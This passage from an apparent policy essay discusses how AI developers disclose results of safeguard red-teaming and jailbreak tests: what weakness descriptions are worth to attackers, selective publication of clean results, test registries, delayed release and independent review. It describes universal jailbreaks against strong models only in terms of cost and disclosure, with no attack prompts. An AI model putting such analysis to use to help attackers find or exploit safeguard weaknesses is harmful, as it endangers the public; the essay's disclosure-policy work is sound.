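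A description of the type of weakness is more valuable to attackers when the model is strong. If a report described a weakness in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol clearly enough to lead an attacker straight to a universal jailbreak, the attacker would save more than $14,200 by FAR.AI's estimate. That is over 80 times the $174 saved by using the ranking. This assumes that the description replaces the whole search. A vague description would save less, but even a tenth of the $14,200 would exceed the savings from the ranking.

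The FAR.AI tester whose expertise helped so much on the two weak models found nothing on the two strongest. Weak models are already easy to break with general knowledge, so another description of their weaknesses gives attackers little new information. A report on a specific weakness in a strong model could give them information that even an experienced tester didn't have.

### When developers publish only their successes

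A failed safeguard test gives a developer both a security reason to hide the result, since it could help attackers, and a commercial one. Swire distinguishes these motives in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that developers like to boast when their models withstand outside red teams, whereas admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. A developer can publish only the tests its safeguards passed without making a false statement.

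This kind of selection can make a clean result, in which a red team fails to break the safeguard, almost uninformative. Suppose a red team breaks 60% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. If a developer commits to publishing one team's result and that result is clean, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If the developer instead hires five independent teams and publishes one clean result if it gets any, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.08, because a weak safeguard would produce at least one clean result 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5) and a strong one almost always would. If all five teams failed to break the safeguard and the reader knew there were no others, the factor would be about 58.

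The public record contains mild examples of selective emphasis. Anthropic's summary of its newer classifiers and OpenAI's list of key points for GPT-5.6 both left out failures, though the companies disclosed them elsewhere. OpenAI's biology bounties are harder to judge because the announcements of new rounds gave no results from earlier ones.

Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, writes that under forced secrecy, software companies exaggerate the quality of their products, flaws remain unfixed, and customers learn nothing. He quotes a Dutch court that blamed damage to the chip maker NXP on its sale of a flawed chip, not on the article that exposed the flaw. The court's reasoning applies well to publishing a safeguard's bypass rate, since the company is responsible for the rate, but less well to publishing a working weapons jailbreak, because the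 public would bear most of the damage.

### Ways to make the record more complete

Developers could register important tests before they begin, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Each entry would list the model version, the harms covered, the number of attempts or hours, the definition of success and a date for reporting the result. If the date passed without a result, readers would know it was missing. Registration would also show when a developer changed the rules during a test, as Anthropic did between stages of its later bounty. An attacker would learn little more than that a test was under way.

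Hall and colleagues also suggest that AI researchers state clearly which threats a model or method does not protect against, as good security engineers do. A registry entry could do this for a safeguard test. For example, an entry for a biology test with fixed prompts would state that the test doesn't cover harms outside biology or attackers who adapt their prompts. The developer would then find it harder to present a clean result as evidence that the whole model is secure.

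Registration would work badly for everyday red teaming, in which testers try whatever seems promising. A developer could also run a private trial first and register only the tests it expected to pass. A more practical rule would require registration for every outside test and for any internal test the developer plans to cite in public. This would leave some private trials unreported, but it would stop developers from choosing which outside results to report.

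Delayed release deals with the risk to users, but the length of the delay should depend on the detail. The headline result could appear on a fixed date, while the type of weakness stays private until the developer has shown that reworded attacks also fail. The studies of software flaws suggest that the first weeks matter most. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If jailbreaks behave similarly, developers should start on a fix immediately instead of waiting until publication is close.

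Some weaknesses may have no fix for years, and Anthropic's draft scale allows reviewers to rate these as more severe. Delaying all results until a fix is ready would therefore keep some of the most serious failures secret the longest, so the headline result needs a set publication date.

A trusted reviewer could read the full report and say publicly whether the public summary leaves out an important failure. AISI, CAISI or the EU's AI Office could do this without revealing any prompts. The reviewer would need the right to publish a disagreement without the developer's approval, which METR did not have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a similar check on severity ratings. Under their proposal, if a company overruled an independent expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the case would appear in published statistics. Review works best with registration,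 because a reviewer can't notice a test that the developer never sends.

### Should developers withhold even the headline result?

In the table, level 2 has very little value for attackers, but a cautious developer could dispute this. Only the developer can repair its safeguards, and it already has the results. Publishing them doesn't help with the repair, so nothing offsets the harm of any help it gives attackers. A terrorist group that had given up on a model might start again after reading that experts broke its biology safeguards in seven hours. The group would know that success was possible and roughly how long to keep trying.

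When the possible harm is very large, even a tiny increase in its probability matters. If a headline raised by one in 100,000 the chance of an attack that killed a million people, it would cause ten deaths on average, which no buyer's convenience would justify. The developer might also fear that officials would overreact to the headline, as Anthropic believes they did with Fable 5, and take away a tool that many defenders use.

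Small risks of very large harms should count, as this argument assumes, but secrecy can create them too. If secrecy let a developer leave a weak safeguard in place, and that raised the chance of the same attack by one in 100,000, the expected toll would also be ten deaths. Nobody has measured either effect, but the effect of secrecy seems likely to be larger, because AISI's published record already gives capable attackers good reason to expect success, and developers don't always act on private reports.

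Keeping failures secret also works badly if developers continue to publish their successes. If a company announces every clean result and says nothing after a failure, an attacker who notices that the latest model has no announcement can guess that it failed testing, while ordinary customers remain unaware. To keep failures secret, the company would have to withhold clean results too, and it would lose some of its best marketing.

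The argument for secrecy is strongest in the short period after testers break a biology safeguard that people had believed to be secure. The news might attract attackers before the developer could respond. Delaying publication by a few weeks would avoid most of that risk. If the developer set the publication date before the test began and kept to it whatever the result, attackers could not infer the result from its silence.
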